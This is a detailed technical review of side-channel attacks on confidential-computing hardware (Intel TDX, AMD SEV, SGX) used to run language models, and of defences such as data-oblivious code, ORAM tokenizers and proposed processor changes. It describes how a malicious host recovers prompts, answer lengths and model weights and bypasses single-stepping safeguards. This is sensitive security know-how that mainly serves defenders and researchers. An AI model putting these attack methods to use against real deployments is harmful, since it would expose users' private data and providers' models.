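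Timing and size can still reveal a few facts about a conversation. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker who has a different GPU in the same server and no special privileges. The attacker measures how long their own GPU takes to access the server's main memory, which takes longer when the victim's GPU is also using it. With these measurements, the attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy, provided its refusals were systematically shorter than its other answers.

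The full attack worked on about two-thirds of newly started victim programs. It required a model that kept part of its data in main memory and transferred that data constantly. A production setup running vLLM, a widely used serving program, transferred data in short bursts and did not leak measurably.

*PAGE404* (2026) used delays in the movement of memory pages to tell when a small Gemma model was processing a prompt and when it was generating the answer, and so estimate the length of each. Confidential mode would not necessarily stop attacks like these, because encrypting a transfer doesn't hide how long it takes. But confidential mode also changes how data move, so only a test could show whether a usable signal remains.

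Some services also move the key-value cache, a model's stored intermediate results for the text so far, from the GPU to ordinary memory. A host that can read this cache needs no side channel to recover prompts. Jo and colleagues cite an attack that uses the model's weights to reconstruct prompts from the cache. The serving program must therefore keep the cache inside the virtual machine or encrypt it.

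*When Agents Handle Secrets* (May 2026), a survey, reports that nobody had systematically studied what the key-value cache or the attention layers reveal through side channels in an enclave. It also says that performance tests of confidential GPUs have mostly used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, ran models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, so confidential GPUs already run larger models than those in either attack on a running TDX machine.

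### Partial shielding

Model owners without a confidential GPU sometimes use partial shielding, which keeps part of the work in an enclave and sends the rest to an ordinary GPU that the host can observe completely. Early designs kept a few sensitive layers in the enclave and left the others exposed. Later designs disguise all the large matrix multiplications before sending them to the GPU, and the enclave holds the secret needed to reverse the disguise.

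Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examine a system of this kind called TransLinkGuard. The owner shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W into a secret order before giving it to the GPU. During inference, the enclave takes a list of activations a, adds a list of random numbers m and shuffles the sum to match the matrix. The two shuffles cancel out, so the GPU returns

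(a + m)W = aW + mW

and the enclave subtracts mW to get the result it needs, aW.

Calculating mW for new random numbers is as much work as calculating aW, so the enclave would gain nothing by using the GPU. Designers therefore prepare a small number of noise lists m₁, …, m_K and their products with W in advance, and mix them in random proportions:

m = α₁m₁ + … + α_K m_K

mW = α₁(m₁W) + … + α_K(m_K W)

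The enclave can now find mW with a few quick multiplications, but the noise is no longer completely random. Suppose there is only one prepared list, (1, 2), and the activations are (3, 5). Depending on the random multiplier, the enclave might send out (4, 7), (7, 13) or (10, 19). In every case, the second number minus twice the first is −1, just as it is for (3, 5), so the noise hides each activation but not this relationship between them.

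Saini and colleagues exploit such regularities to find the secret order of the rows, and with it the weights. They recover the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes, and report that the method scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They assume an enclave with no side channels. Exact recovery of weights is thus feasible for very large models if the protection scheme exposes a disguised copy of them to the attacker.

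Partial shielding can also expose the inputs. Soter, for example, disguises the weights by multiplying them by a secret number but gives the GPU the inputs unencrypted. That may be acceptable when the model runs on the user's own device, since the user already knows the input, but in a cloud it would reveal customers' data to the host.

### Private inference services

Among the companies Hornetz and colleagues mention, Meta uses enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp, Google runs generative AI in them, and Anthropic has developed software for loading models into confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's Azure cloud combines such machines with confidential H100 GPUs. A company that runs enclaves on servers it owns is in effect promising to protect users from its own administrators, who control the host.

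According to Hornetz and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, most deployments exclude microarchitectural side channels from their threat models, leaving application developers to deal with them. This describes deployments in general, and any of the companies named may have added defences. A customer comparing services would need to know whether the tokenizer is data-oblivious, whether any layers run on the main processor, and whether the software skips inactive neurons there.

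### Many users at once

Commercial services usually batch requests from many users, because the GPU can then load each weight once for the whole batch. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider runs one confidential virtual machine for all its users. But the attacks on TDX observed one user's request at a time, and Jo and colleagues assume that each user has a separate virtual machine.

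The effect of batching depends on the leak. If the program reads a neuron's weights whenever any user's token activates it, the host sees only that at least one did. For n unrelated tokens and a neuron that each one activates with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a neuron is active for half of all tokens, a program that batches one token from each of eight users reads that neuron's weights 99.6% of the time. The host learns about 0.04 bits about the whole batch, instead of one bit about a single user's token. A neuron that is active for 1.5% of tokens reveals more in a batch of 32, about 0.96 bits for the whole batch. That is 0.03 bits per token, compared with 0.11 for a single user.

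Large batches also make skipping neurons less worthwhile, because most neurons will be needed by at least one user. But a batch mixes users' activity only if the program processes the whole batch in one pass. PowerInfer processes a prompt's tokens one at a time in each layer, which let Jo and colleagues separate them. If a server did the same with different users' tokens, the host could separate those too. An attacker with an account might also fill the rest of the batch with text that leaves the watched neurons inactive, so that any activity in those neurons comes from the victim.

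Batching offers little protection against the tokenizer attack, since a server normally tokenizes prompts separately before combining them. Several tokenizers running at once would interleave their memory accesses, but the host can see which virtual processor caused each page fault and might be able to separate them. Batching also doesn't hide the length of an answer if the host can count the encrypted packets sent to each user.

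Giving each user a separate virtual machine keeps prompts away from other users and the model's provider, but it prevents batching across users and requires a copy of the model for each one. Li and colleagues calculate that an H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold only three copies of a 13-billion-parameter model. Separate virtual machines also give the host a trace that contains only one person's text.

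## Making memory accesses independent of secrets

Activation functions, tokenizers and programs that skip neurons leak because their instructions or memory addresses depend on the data. Developers can remove this dependence in software. Removing the branches from an image classifier adds about 1% to its running time, but hiding which entry a table lookup reads can make the lookup hundreds of times slower.

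### What the host must not be able to tell

Let T(s) be the trace that the host records while a program processes the secret s. The program is data-oblivious if, for any two secrets s and s′ with the same public properties,

T(s) ≈ T(s′)

where ≈ means that the host cannot tell the two traces apart. In the simplest case they are identical, as with a loop that reads every weight in a fixed order. Other programs make random choices, so their traces differ from run to run even when the secret stays the same. It is then enough that both secrets produce each possible trace with the same probability, or so nearly the same that no feasible computation could detect the difference.

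An equivalent test is whether someone who knows only the public properties could fake a convincing trace. If so, the host learns nothing beyond those properties from the real trace. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the definition to prove that a system for training networks is secure.

The public properties are whatever the trace still reveals. For an image classifier, they include the size of the image and the sizes of the layers. For a chatbot, they include the length of the prompt, unless the program pads every prompt to the same length. With full padding, if the longest permitted prompt has 8,000 tokens, a ten-token question takes as much processing as one that long. Rounding lengths up to one of a few sizes is a compromise that takes less computation.

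### Removing branches

A program can compute ReLU without a branch by using the number's sign bit, which is 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones. It fills a mask with the opposite of that bit and combines the mask with the number using AND, which gives 1 only where both have a 1. With four-bit whole numbers, this works as follows:

5 is 0101, the mask is 1111, and 0101 AND 1111 = 0101, or 5

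−3 is 1101, the mask is 0000, and 1101 AND 0000 = 0000, or 0

The processor executes the same instructions in both cases. A conditional move has the same effect, and either method can also keep the larger of two numbers for max-pooling.

*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) applied such techniques to machine learning in SGX. According to Grover and colleagues, Ohrimenko's team rewrote five algorithms by hand, and obliviousness added about 0.3% to the running time of a neural network for handwritten digits.

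Grover and colleagues automated this work in Privado. They first demonstrated the need for it by using the branches in the last ReLU layers of an unprotected network to identify the digit in an image with 97% accuracy. Their tool marks the inputs, weights and biases as secret, follows them through the Torch library's source code, and lists every "if" that depends on them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the program either assigned a value or did nothing, so the tool could replace each "if" with a conditional move.

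The tests covered 11 image classifiers with up to 61 million parameters. Running them obliviously in SGX took 17% longer on average than running them unprotected, but the conditional moves accounted for only about 1%. Most of the added time came from moving memory pages in and out of the enclave, which at the time had about 90 MB of usable memory. Matrix multiplication needed no changes.

The researchers also recorded every instruction and address for all their test images, and the recordings did not differ. Such a test can find leaks only in functions the tested networks call. The two networks they describe in detail use ReLU, so testing them would not have exposed the branches behind sigmoid and tanh.

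### Reading the whole table

Branch-free code does not hide a lookup such as `table[x]`, because the address itself depends on the secret. One remedy is to read every entry and keep only the one that is needed. To select the third entry of the table (7, 4, 9, 2), the program calculates

0 × 7 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 2 = 9

The program computes the zeros and the one by comparing each position with the secret position, without branching. The host sees four reads in the same order whichever entry the program selects.

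Scanning the whole table on every lookup works well for small tables, but the work grows with the number of entries. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and 280,147 rules for merging short fragments into longer ones. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured about 15.5 lookups per token. If each lookup scanned both tables, the program would read about 6.3 million entries per token (408,147 × 15.5).

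### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) reads only some of the entries but keeps changing where they are stored, so the addresses look random. The square-root variant stores N entries and √N dummies in a secret random order. It also has a small store for recently used entries, called the stash, which the program always reads from beginning to end. A lookup has three steps:

1. Search the stash for the entry.
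2. If the entry is not there, read it from its slot in the main table. If it is there, read the next unused dummy instead.
3. Put the entry in the stash.

After √N lookups, the program empties the stash and shuffles the whole table into a new secret order.

For example, four entries and two dummies might occupy six slots in the order C, dummy 1, A, D, dummy 2, B. If the program looks up A twice, it first reads slot 3, then finds A in the stash and reads dummy 1 from slot 2 instead. If it looks up A and then D, it reads slots 3 and 4. In both cases the host sees reads of two different, apparently random slots. The program then reshuffles before it has to read any slot again.

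The shuffle must also be oblivious. The usual method is a sorting procedure that compares the same pairs of positions whatever they contain, which takes on the order of N × (log N)² steps. For Llama 3.1's tokenizer, √N is 639, so the program must shuffle about 408,000 entries after every 639 lookups, or roughly every 41 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that this made tokenization 114 times slower, compared with 3.6 times slower when the time spent shuffling was excluded.

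Tree-based ORAM avoids the large shuffle. It stores the entries in a binary tree, reads a whole path from the root to a leaf for each lookup, and then assigns the entry to a new random path. However, the program must keep a record of each entry's path, and reading that record requires further oblivious lookups. The version Lee and colleagues tested made tokenization 19.3 times slower. They also tried running the tokenizer on the GPU, where the host cannot see the addresses, but that was 632 times slower because merging fragments does not suit a GPU.

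### Acceptable or impractical?

Hornetz and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack on tokenizers. They stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an oblivious map, a lookup table whose memory accesses do not depend on the text being looked up. The map was 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary hash map, but still took only microseconds per token. They measured this on a desktop processor, not inside TDX.

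The map needs a fixed amount of space for each token's text. The longest token is 128 bytes, and a smaller limit excludes some of the vocabulary. The researchers counted how often the excluded tokens occurred in a sample of more than 100 million tokens. A dash marks a count they did not report.

| Space per token | Tokens dropped from the vocabulary | Share of tokens in the sample |
|---|---|---|
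| 64 bytes | 346 | 0.0002% |
| 32 bytes | 3,976 | 0.0018% |
| 16 bytes | – | 0.045% |
| 8 bytes | – | 10.06% |

Limiting tokens to 32 bytes removes about 3% of the vocabulary but affects fewer than two in every 100,000 tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. The tokenizer can split the affected text into shorter tokens. The share of affected tokens might be higher in program code with long runs of spaces, or in languages whose characters take three bytes each.

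Hornetz and colleagues call the slowdown acceptable, whereas Lee and colleagues cite the same measurements as evidence that the approach is impractical. They disagree mostly about how long the model itself takes to run. Hornetz and colleagues argue that inference dominates the running time for short prompts, and they suggest a different cryptographic method for long ones. Their attack used small models on a CPU. Lee and colleagues used an H100 GPU, which processes a prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 40 microseconds per token. At that speed, a tokenizer that makes 15 lookups per token, each taking a few microseconds, can take as long as the model. With tree-based ORAM, users would wait 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of an answer.

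Answers are easier to protect. The model produces a token only every few tens of milliseconds, so a lookup of a few microseconds barely affects the time between tokens. Lee and colleagues measured a change of less than 1%.

### Shuffling in the background

Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, makes square-root ORAM practical by relying on the fact that a tokenizer's tables never change while the service is running. It keeps several copies of the tables, each in a different secret order. When one copy has used up its lookups, the program switches to the next and reshuffles the first in the background. For Llama, each copy serves 16,000 lookups instead of 639. This requires a much larger stash, but scanning it takes only about 2 microseconds.

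OTRO also divides long prompts into chunks and tokenizes one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one. For Llama, it needs 29 copies and about 1.6 GB of additional memory.

Lee and colleagues tested four models in a TDX virtual machine with a confidential H100. With 2,000-word prompts, three of the models took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce a first token as they did with the ordinary tokenizer, though the wait was only around 260 milliseconds. With 100,000-word prompts, the first token arrived 2–4% sooner than with the ordinary tokenizer.

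That gain came from the chunking, not the protection. The ordinary tokenizer processed the whole prompt before the GPU started, and it would presumably have been faster with chunking too. Without chunking, the protected tokenizer added 24–71% to the wait for 100,000-word prompts. With chunking, the GPU's work on long prompts can hide the extra time that oblivious tokenization takes.

In a test with many simultaneous requests, OTRO handled at most 2% fewer requests per second than the ordinary system. Its 99th-percentile latency was 3–4% higher at full load and 13–28% higher at lighter loads.

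The cost stays hidden only if the program can reshuffle copies as fast as the GPU uses them up:

R × s ≥ τ × P

Here R is the number of copies the program can reshuffle per second, s is the number of lookups per copy, τ is the number of lookups per token, and P is the number of tokens the GPU can process per second. For Llama, the left side (Rs) is 28 × 16,000 = 448,000 lookups per second, and the right side (τP) is 15.5 × 25,000 = 387,500. For the fourth model, Gemma with 4 billion parameters, the program can supply 272,000 lookups per second but needs to supply about 960,000. With prompts longer than 16,000 words, this model took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as usual to produce its first token.

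By the same figures, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma also falls short, with 272,000 lookups against 331,000, although Lee and colleagues count it among the models that meet the condition. It still showed no delay with the longest prompts, possibly because GPUs slow down as each token has more earlier text to take into account. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but it implies that a faster GPU requires more reshuffling. Reshuffling also occupies the main processor. Lee and colleagues assume at least one thread per copy, or 29 for Llama, on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

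#### What remains visible

OTRO's proof covers any two prompts that need the same number of lookups. Prompts of equal length may need different numbers of lookups, so the count can reveal something about the text.

Lee and colleagues measured this leak with 20,000 real chatbot prompts, assuming that the attacker had the full list and wanted to identify the one a user had sent. The length in bytes narrowed the list to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts, and the exact number of lookups narrowed it to about three. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups to round the total up to a multiple of 1,600, which brings the number of candidates back to about 46. This takes at most 92 milliseconds, much of it while the GPU is busy.

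OTRO protects the table lookups but not the loop that merges fragments within each word. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this loop's memory accesses can reveal each word's length and number of tokens, so their conclusion that the host learns only the prompt's length is too strong. They argue that the prompt's length already reveals this information, but it does not show how that length is divided among the words. A host that learned that a prompt's words had 2, 3, 2 and 4 characters could rule out most prompts of the same total length. Lee and colleagues leave an oblivious version of the loop to future work.

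### Networks that skip neurons

A network that skips inactive neurons becomes data-oblivious if it stops skipping them, but it loses the speed it gained by doing so. In the models that Jo and colleagues examined, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens. Using every neuron's outgoing weights for every token would take roughly 4 to 67 times as many calculations in that part of the network. A mixture-of-experts model that chooses four of 32 experts would do eight times as much work in its expert layers if it ran them all.

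Qu and colleagues designed TENNOR to preserve some of the saving when training networks with very wide output layers, such as one that assigns Wikipedia articles to 325,000 categories. Their network uses only the neurons likely to respond strongly to an example, and finds them with a hash function that tends to put similar lists of numbers in the same bucket. The function compares the numbers at a few fixed positions in a list and records which position holds the largest. For both (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), it records the second position.

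An ordinary program opens only the matching buckets, so the host can see which ones it opened. TENNOR scans every bucket in a fixed order, compares each with the requests from a batch of training examples, and copies the neurons from those that match. It pads every bucket to the same size, and compares and copies without branching. It then trains only the copied neurons.

Inside TDX, with 44 threads, TENNOR took about 26 minutes to process a batch of 32 examples from the largest dataset. A version that used tree-based ORAM took 208 hours, or 470 times as long, though it ran on a single thread. On the smallest dataset, with eight threads, TENNOR was 14 times faster. TENNOR is still too slow to be practical for large datasets. The researchers extrapolate that one pass through the largest would take 24,364 hours, or nearly three years.

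The speedups are relative to ORAM, and a program that calculated every neuron's output might be faster still. The output layer for the largest dataset has about 325,000 neurons with 128 weights each. Calculating all of its outputs for 32 examples takes 1.3 billion multiplications, and a complete training step takes about three times as many, or 4 billion.

Another measurement by Qu and colleagues suggests how long training the whole output layer would take. TENNOR does not hide which of an example's inputs are non-zero, so if each input stands for a word, the host can see which words a document contains. Including all the zeros in the calculation would hide this. For the largest dataset, that would require 6.6 billion multiplications per batch, which Qu and colleagues found adds at most 0.07% to the running time, or about one second. At a similar rate, training the whole output layer would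 take about a second rather than 26 minutes, so skipping neurons obliviously seems to take far more time than it saves in this case.

### What data-oblivious code leaves exposed

A compiler can add branches to a program whose source code has none. To guard against this, Qu and colleagues switched off the compiler's optimisations and wrote the most sensitive operations in assembly language, which the compiler leaves unchanged. They still do not claim that the whole compiled program is oblivious. Switching off optimisation isn't a general solution, since it made ReLU leak in one of the libraries that Spielman and colleagues examined. Developers have to inspect the machine code, and do so again whenever they change the compiler or its settings.

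Whether code counts as oblivious also depends on what the definition includes in the trace. OTRO branches on the text when it checks whether it has found the right entry. Lee and colleagues accept this branch because a host that watches only cache lines cannot see it, but a host that could count instructions might. Privado, OTRO and TENNOR exclude timing from their guarantees, so they offer no protection where an instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others.

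Fixed addresses also do not stop ciphertexts from repeating. When a bucket does not match a request, TENNOR writes back the old contents of the request's buffer, so an unchanged ciphertext would reveal that there was no match. TDX hides the ciphertext from the host's software. Qu and colleagues expect TENNOR to run on AMD's SEV with few or no changes, but on AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, it would also have to disguise the values it writes.

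The architecture also remains visible, because the sizes of the layers are among the public properties unless the program pads the layers too.

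## Processor safeguards and the dispute over responsibility

The host can still observe data-oblivious code but learns nothing useful from it. Processor makers can instead restrict what the host observes, which would also protect programs that have not been made data-oblivious. Intel has built safeguards against single-stepping and direct control of the page tables. Researchers have bypassed both, and Intel and AMD hold that developers must prevent the remaining leaks in their own code.

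### Single-stepping

To single-step an enclave, the host needs a timer interrupt to arrive during the enclave's next instruction. Most instructions finish too quickly for the timer to hit them reliably, so attackers slow the instruction down, which they can do by clearing the processor's stored page locations so that it has to look them up again.

SGX's countermeasure, AEX-Notify, removes the delay. It notifies the enclave of an interrupt, and the enclave runs a short handler that loads what the next instruction needs. That instruction then runs at normal speed, so the attacker can no longer time an interrupt to hit it. This works only if the software inside the enclave uses the handler.

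TDX does not depend on the software inside the virtual machine. Every interrupt passes control to the TDX module first, and the module decides when to inform the hypervisor. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, describe two checks that the module originally made:

- **Distance.** An x86 instruction is at most 15 bytes long. If the program's position had advanced by more than 30 bytes, the module concluded that at least two instructions had run.
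- **Time.** The module checked whether at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter had passed since the virtual machine last started running.

If either condition held, the module treated the interrupt as normal. Otherwise, it picked a random number between 1 and 32 and ran that many more instructions with interrupts switched off before returning control. The hypervisor would then be unable to determine exactly how far the program had got.

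Wilke and colleagues defeated the time check by slowing the processor. The timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor can lower the speed of the core that runs the virtual machine. They slowed the core from 2.8 GHz to 0.8 GHz. If the counter ticks at 2.8 GHz, 4,096 ticks last about 1.5 microseconds, and the slowed core completes only about 1,170 cycles in that time. Entering the virtual machine, running one instruction and leaving took longer than that, so the module detected nothing suspicious. In a test with 1.26 million instructions, the host never skipped one.

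They also found a leak in the countermeasure, which they call StumbleStepping. To run 20 extra instructions, the module enters and leaves the virtual machine 20 times, and each time it reads the memory that holds the machine's processor state. The hypervisor cannot read that memory, but it can watch one of its cache lines from another core and count the accesses. This reveals the number of instructions executed without defeating the detection. The counts are slightly noisy, so the attacker may need repeated measurements to distinguish runs that differ by only a few instructions. The attacker also can't pause the program after a chosen instruction.

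#### Intel's changes

In response to *TDXDown* (2024), Intel announced a fix for the time check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and rated the flaw's severity at 2.5 out of 10. Intel did not fix StumbleStepping, because it considers instruction counting outside the scope of the safeguard. Wilke and colleagues had suggested fixing it by letting the processor run the whole random number of instructions in one burst, so that the module would enter the virtual machine only once, whatever the number.

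According to Hornetz and colleagues, the new version counts instructions with the processor's performance counters instead of measuring time, so slowing the core no longer helps. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues bypassed this version too. The safeguard's random numbers come from a generator whose state is shared by all the virtual machines on a core, so an attacker running their own virtual machine on the same core can work out the state and predict the next numbers. As a simplified example, if the next three numbers are 9, 4 and 1, the attacker uses up the 9 and the 4 on their own machine and interrupts the victim when the 1 is due. Rauscher and colleagues achieved over 99.99% accuracy, which they say is higher than without the safeguard.

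The attack is slow, at 3.7 milliseconds per step. Park and colleagues stepped through about four million instructions per run to recover an architecture from SGX. At this speed, one run would take about four hours, and fifty runs would take more than eight days. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a program with a time limit would detect the delay, and that Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw. But an attacker who needs to step through only 1,000 instructions can do so in under four seconds.

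In a doctoral dissertation, Wilke showed that a host can also single-step AMD's SEV-SNP machines and provided software for doing so. Better defences against single-stepping would mainly hinder attacks on architectures and weights, because these attacks count or time individual instructions. Such defences would not have protected the language models in TDX machines, because Hornetz et al. and Jo et al. recovered text without single-stepping.

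### Page faults

In Intel TDX, only the TDX module can change the page tables, but the host can still request that it block pages. A cloud provider may have a legitimate need to do this when it moves a page to disk because memory is short, or moves a running virtual machine to another server. Blocking the page ensures that the virtual machine isn't using it during the move. If the virtual machine then needs a blocked page, the hypervisor needs the page's address to make it available again. The module therefore reports the address to the hypervisor, which gives the host the information that an attacker wants.

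The interface also makes it easier for an attacker to find the relevant memory pages. The hypervisor can ask the module to merge 4 KB pages into 2 MB regions or split them again. A virtual machine with 8 GB of memory has about two million small pages but only 4,096 large regions, so an attacker can watch the regions first, find the few that matter, and split only those.

Google (2023) listed blocked pages as a possible side channel in a review of TDX, before the hardware was available to test. Hornetz and colleagues later showed that the channel works in practice and proposed two changes. The first would let customers who do not need live migration or swapping switch off the blocking commands, which TDX does not currently allow. The second would give future processors a set of pages that the host cannot block while the virtual machine exists, and a tokenizer's table could be stored there.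 Both changes would reduce the provider's control over its memory. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the Flashbots research group's forum, proposes TDExit-Notify, which would notify the protected software of exits from a TDX machine, extending an approach used in SGX.

*HyperTEE*, a 2024 research design by Bai, Li and colleagues, moves all enclave management to separate processor cores with their own memory. These cores hold the page tables and handle page faults, so the operating system does not learn which page an enclave needed. They hide individual memory requests by serving them from a reserve. When the system needs memory back, the cores choose at random how many pages to give up and which ones. The host cannot block a page of its choice and wait for the enclave to use it, as it can with TDX.

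On a prototype built from programmable chips, this slowed enclaves by 2.0% on average and other programs by 1.9%. The added hardware would occupy less than 1% of a chip's area. However, the design protects against only some of the attacks. Enclaves still run on ordinary cores next to other programs, and Bai and colleagues state that these enclaves are no better protected from microarchitectural attacks on their own execution than those in existing products. Timer interrupts still go to the operating system.

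### Caches

Prime+Probe works because the attacker and the victim compete for space in the same cache. Partitioning divides the cache so that neither can push out the other's data, but it leaves each program with less cache. Some server processors already offer a version of partitioning for performance reasons. However, the host normally decides how to divide the cache, so trusted firmware would have to control the division to protect against a malicious host.

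Partitioning alone would probably not stop the cache attacks that Hornetz and colleagues developed for TDX, because these exploit how the processor handles encryption keys rather than competition for cache space. Every memory address includes a key number, which identifies the key of each TDX machine. If the host tries to read a TDX machine's memory, it uses the same physical address with a different key number. The processor does not keep copies under both key numbers in the cache at once, so it first removes the TDX machine's copy.

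The host can measure the time this takes. On one of the processors tested, the host's read took about 350 cycles if the TDX machine had not used the line, over 150 cycles more if the machine had read the line, and longer still if it had written to the line. TSX-Probe detects the same conflict without a clock.

Hornetz and colleagues suggest including the key number in cache tags, the labels a processor uses to find and manage cached data, so that copies under different keys could coexist. If a TDX machine had address 1,000 in the cache under key 5 and the host read address 1,000 under key 0, the processor would treat them as unrelated and fetch the host's data from memory. The host would see the same delay whether or not the TDX machine had used the cache line. Wilke and colleagues write that the key number is already part of the tag, and that a separate rule for keeping caches consistent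 removes the older copy. If so, Intel would have to change that rule rather than the tag. The processor could also block such reads by the host with an error.

These changes require new processors, and nobody has measured their overhead. Even with them, Prime+Probe would still work if the cache was not partitioned. Rauscher and colleagues found that `clflush`, an instruction that removes a line from the cache, works on a TDX machine's memory despite Intel's defences. They used it to recover an AES key from a leaky implementation after observing 8,986 encryptions. MWAIT-Probe would probably still work too, because the processor also ignores the key number in that attack.

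### Detection inside the virtual machine

A customer who cannot prevent observation might still detect it, because blocking pages and probing the cache cause extra page faults and cache misses. Hornetz and colleagues propose, but did not build or test, a monitor inside the virtual machine that reads the processor's performance counters and raises an alarm when the counts differ too much from normal.

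Some attacks would be easy to detect because they greatly slow the program under attack. In Wilke and colleagues' tests, single-stepping made creating cryptographic signatures about 100 times slower, and StumbleStepping made it about 500 times slower. The search for a tokenizer's table made inference about ten times slower for six hours. But SparSEEty slowed the models by only a few per cent, and MWAIT-Probe causes no page faults. Detection may also come too late, since the tokenizer attack needs to observe a prompt only once.

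An attacker can also work slowly. Working on one page of the tokenizer's table for 10 seconds every ten minutes, an attacker would need 15 days to cover all 2,175 pages and would slow the program less than 2% of the time. An owner who restarted the program every day would limit this attacker to 144 pages between restarts. Daily restarts would be less effective against the faster search that Hornetz and colleagues describe but did not evaluate.

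A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these attacks but raise more false alarms, because page faults also increase when a provider moves memory around, and cache misses increase when another customer's program is busy. If a monitor checked each virtual machine once a minute and wrongly raised an alarm in one out of every 1,000 checks, a company with 1,000 machines would have to investigate about 1,440 false alarms a day. If the monitor shut the service down instead of raising an alarm, normal maintenance could cause outages.

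### Who should fix the leaks

In an April 2026 notice responding to the work of Hornetz and colleagues, Intel attributed the attack to secret-dependent memory accesses, which the host can infer through "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware. Intel said that enclave developers can prevent this type of attack by following its guidance. In a May bulletin, AMD classed all the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It recommended constant-time, or data-oblivious, algorithms and advised developers to avoid secret-dependent accesses "where appropriate".

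Hornetz and colleagues had already objected that this division of labour shifts the burden to application developers, who lack practical, general-purpose tools to find leaks, let alone remove them.

The case for leaving the problem to software depends on three claims:

1. The leaks occur only in programs whose instructions or memory addresses depend on secrets.
2. Developers can write programs that avoid this at an acceptable cost.
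3. Developers know which parts to change and can check the result.

#### Do the leaks come only from careless code?

Intel is right about tokenizers, activation functions and skipped neurons, where data-oblivious code removes the leak.

The claim does not hold for every leak in a neural network. Data-oblivious code does not hide layer sizes or the time AMX saves on zeros. On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, it also does not hide repeated ciphertexts. AMD covers ciphertexts in separate guidance, which a developer who followed only the May bulletin would miss.

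#### Can developers afford to avoid them?

Branch-free activation functions add almost no running time, and OTRO hides much of the overhead for long prompts, but protecting a model that skips neurons would remove most of the time saved by skipping them. With the phrase "where appropriate", AMD leaves such decisions to developers, many of whom will not know what information the faster option leaks.

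Some partial defenses add less overhead. Hornetz and colleagues note that a tokenizer could use a secret, random hash function, so that an attacker would not know which tokens share a bucket and would have to recover the secret before using the published method. They don't consider this a complete solution, because an attack that does not need the list of buckets might still work.

#### Can they find the leaks?

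Cryptographic libraries are the most favourable case for the vendors, because the libraries' developers have worked on side channels for years. Wilke and colleagues still found leaks in two of the six they examined, OpenSSL and wolfSSL. Each signature in a common scheme uses a secret random number, and an attacker who learns a few bits of that number for enough signatures can calculate the signing key. The two libraries shortened a longer random number by division, then corrected the result in a loop whose number of rounds depended on the secret number. Earlier researchers had noticed this leak and judged it negligible, but for one type of key it revealed 15 bits in about one or two of every 100,000 signatures.

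In its 2024 announcement, Intel left the libraries' maintainers to fix these flaws. wolfSSL fixed its leak and gave it an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenSSL acknowledged its leak and worked on a fix, but its policy is not to assign such entries to side channels that require the attacker to be on the same machine. A customer who monitors the catalogue would therefore not have learned of OpenSSL's leak there.

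Developers of machine-learning libraries are in a worse position than developers of cryptographic libraries. Hornetz and colleagues cite an Intel guide whose title limits it to cryptographic implementations. A neural network also has far more secret-dependent data to protect, and Spielman and colleagues found that when its activation functions are safe, this is often by accident. The leak in llama.cpp came from a hash map, which programmers use in all kinds of software without thinking of it as a security risk.

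Some useful tools exist, so Hornetz and colleagues overstate their point somewhat if they mean that there are none. Grover and colleagues' tool covers only the Torch library. Wilke and colleagues first found the wolfSSL leak with Microwalk, but they were using it on cryptographic code. Developers could use TDXRay, which is public, to see what their program reveals to a TDX host, but it shows only which memory the program touched, not how to change the program. None of these tools lets a developer produce a leak-free version of a complete language-model server.

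#### Where each fix belongs

The advantage of confidential virtual machines over SGX is that they can run existing programs almost unchanged. They lose much of that advantage if customers have to rewrite their software to keep its data secret from the host. SecurityWeek quotes Stefan Gast, who worked on a similar attack, as saying that attacks by an untrusted hypervisor are exactly what SEV and TDX are meant to prevent.

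The vendors can reasonably answer that they promise only to stop the hypervisor from reading memory, not to stop it from learning anything at all. Hiding every effect of a computation would require a processor to give up much of the sharing that makes cloud computing cheap. Intel also treats its defence against single-stepping as an additional layer of security rather than a guarantee, and the two successful attacks on it suggest this caution is justified.

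Both sides could agree on what to do next. Hornetz and colleagues recommend oblivious lookups in the short term and better hardware in the long term. Many models use the same few tokenizer libraries, so the libraries' maintainers could protect many services with one change. Only Intel can let customers switch off page blocking or change how the cache handles keys. Companies that run confidential services can decide not to skip neurons on the main processor. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and at least six such companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

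### What attestation tells a customer

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains how TDX produces the signed report that a customer checks before sending secrets. While the virtual machine starts, the TDX module calculates a fingerprint of the machine's initial contents. The report combines this fingerprint with details of the platform, and a special SGX enclave signs the report. Intel provides the means to verify that the signature comes from a genuine Intel platform. The customer must then compare the report with their own requirements and decide whether the machine is trustworthy enough.

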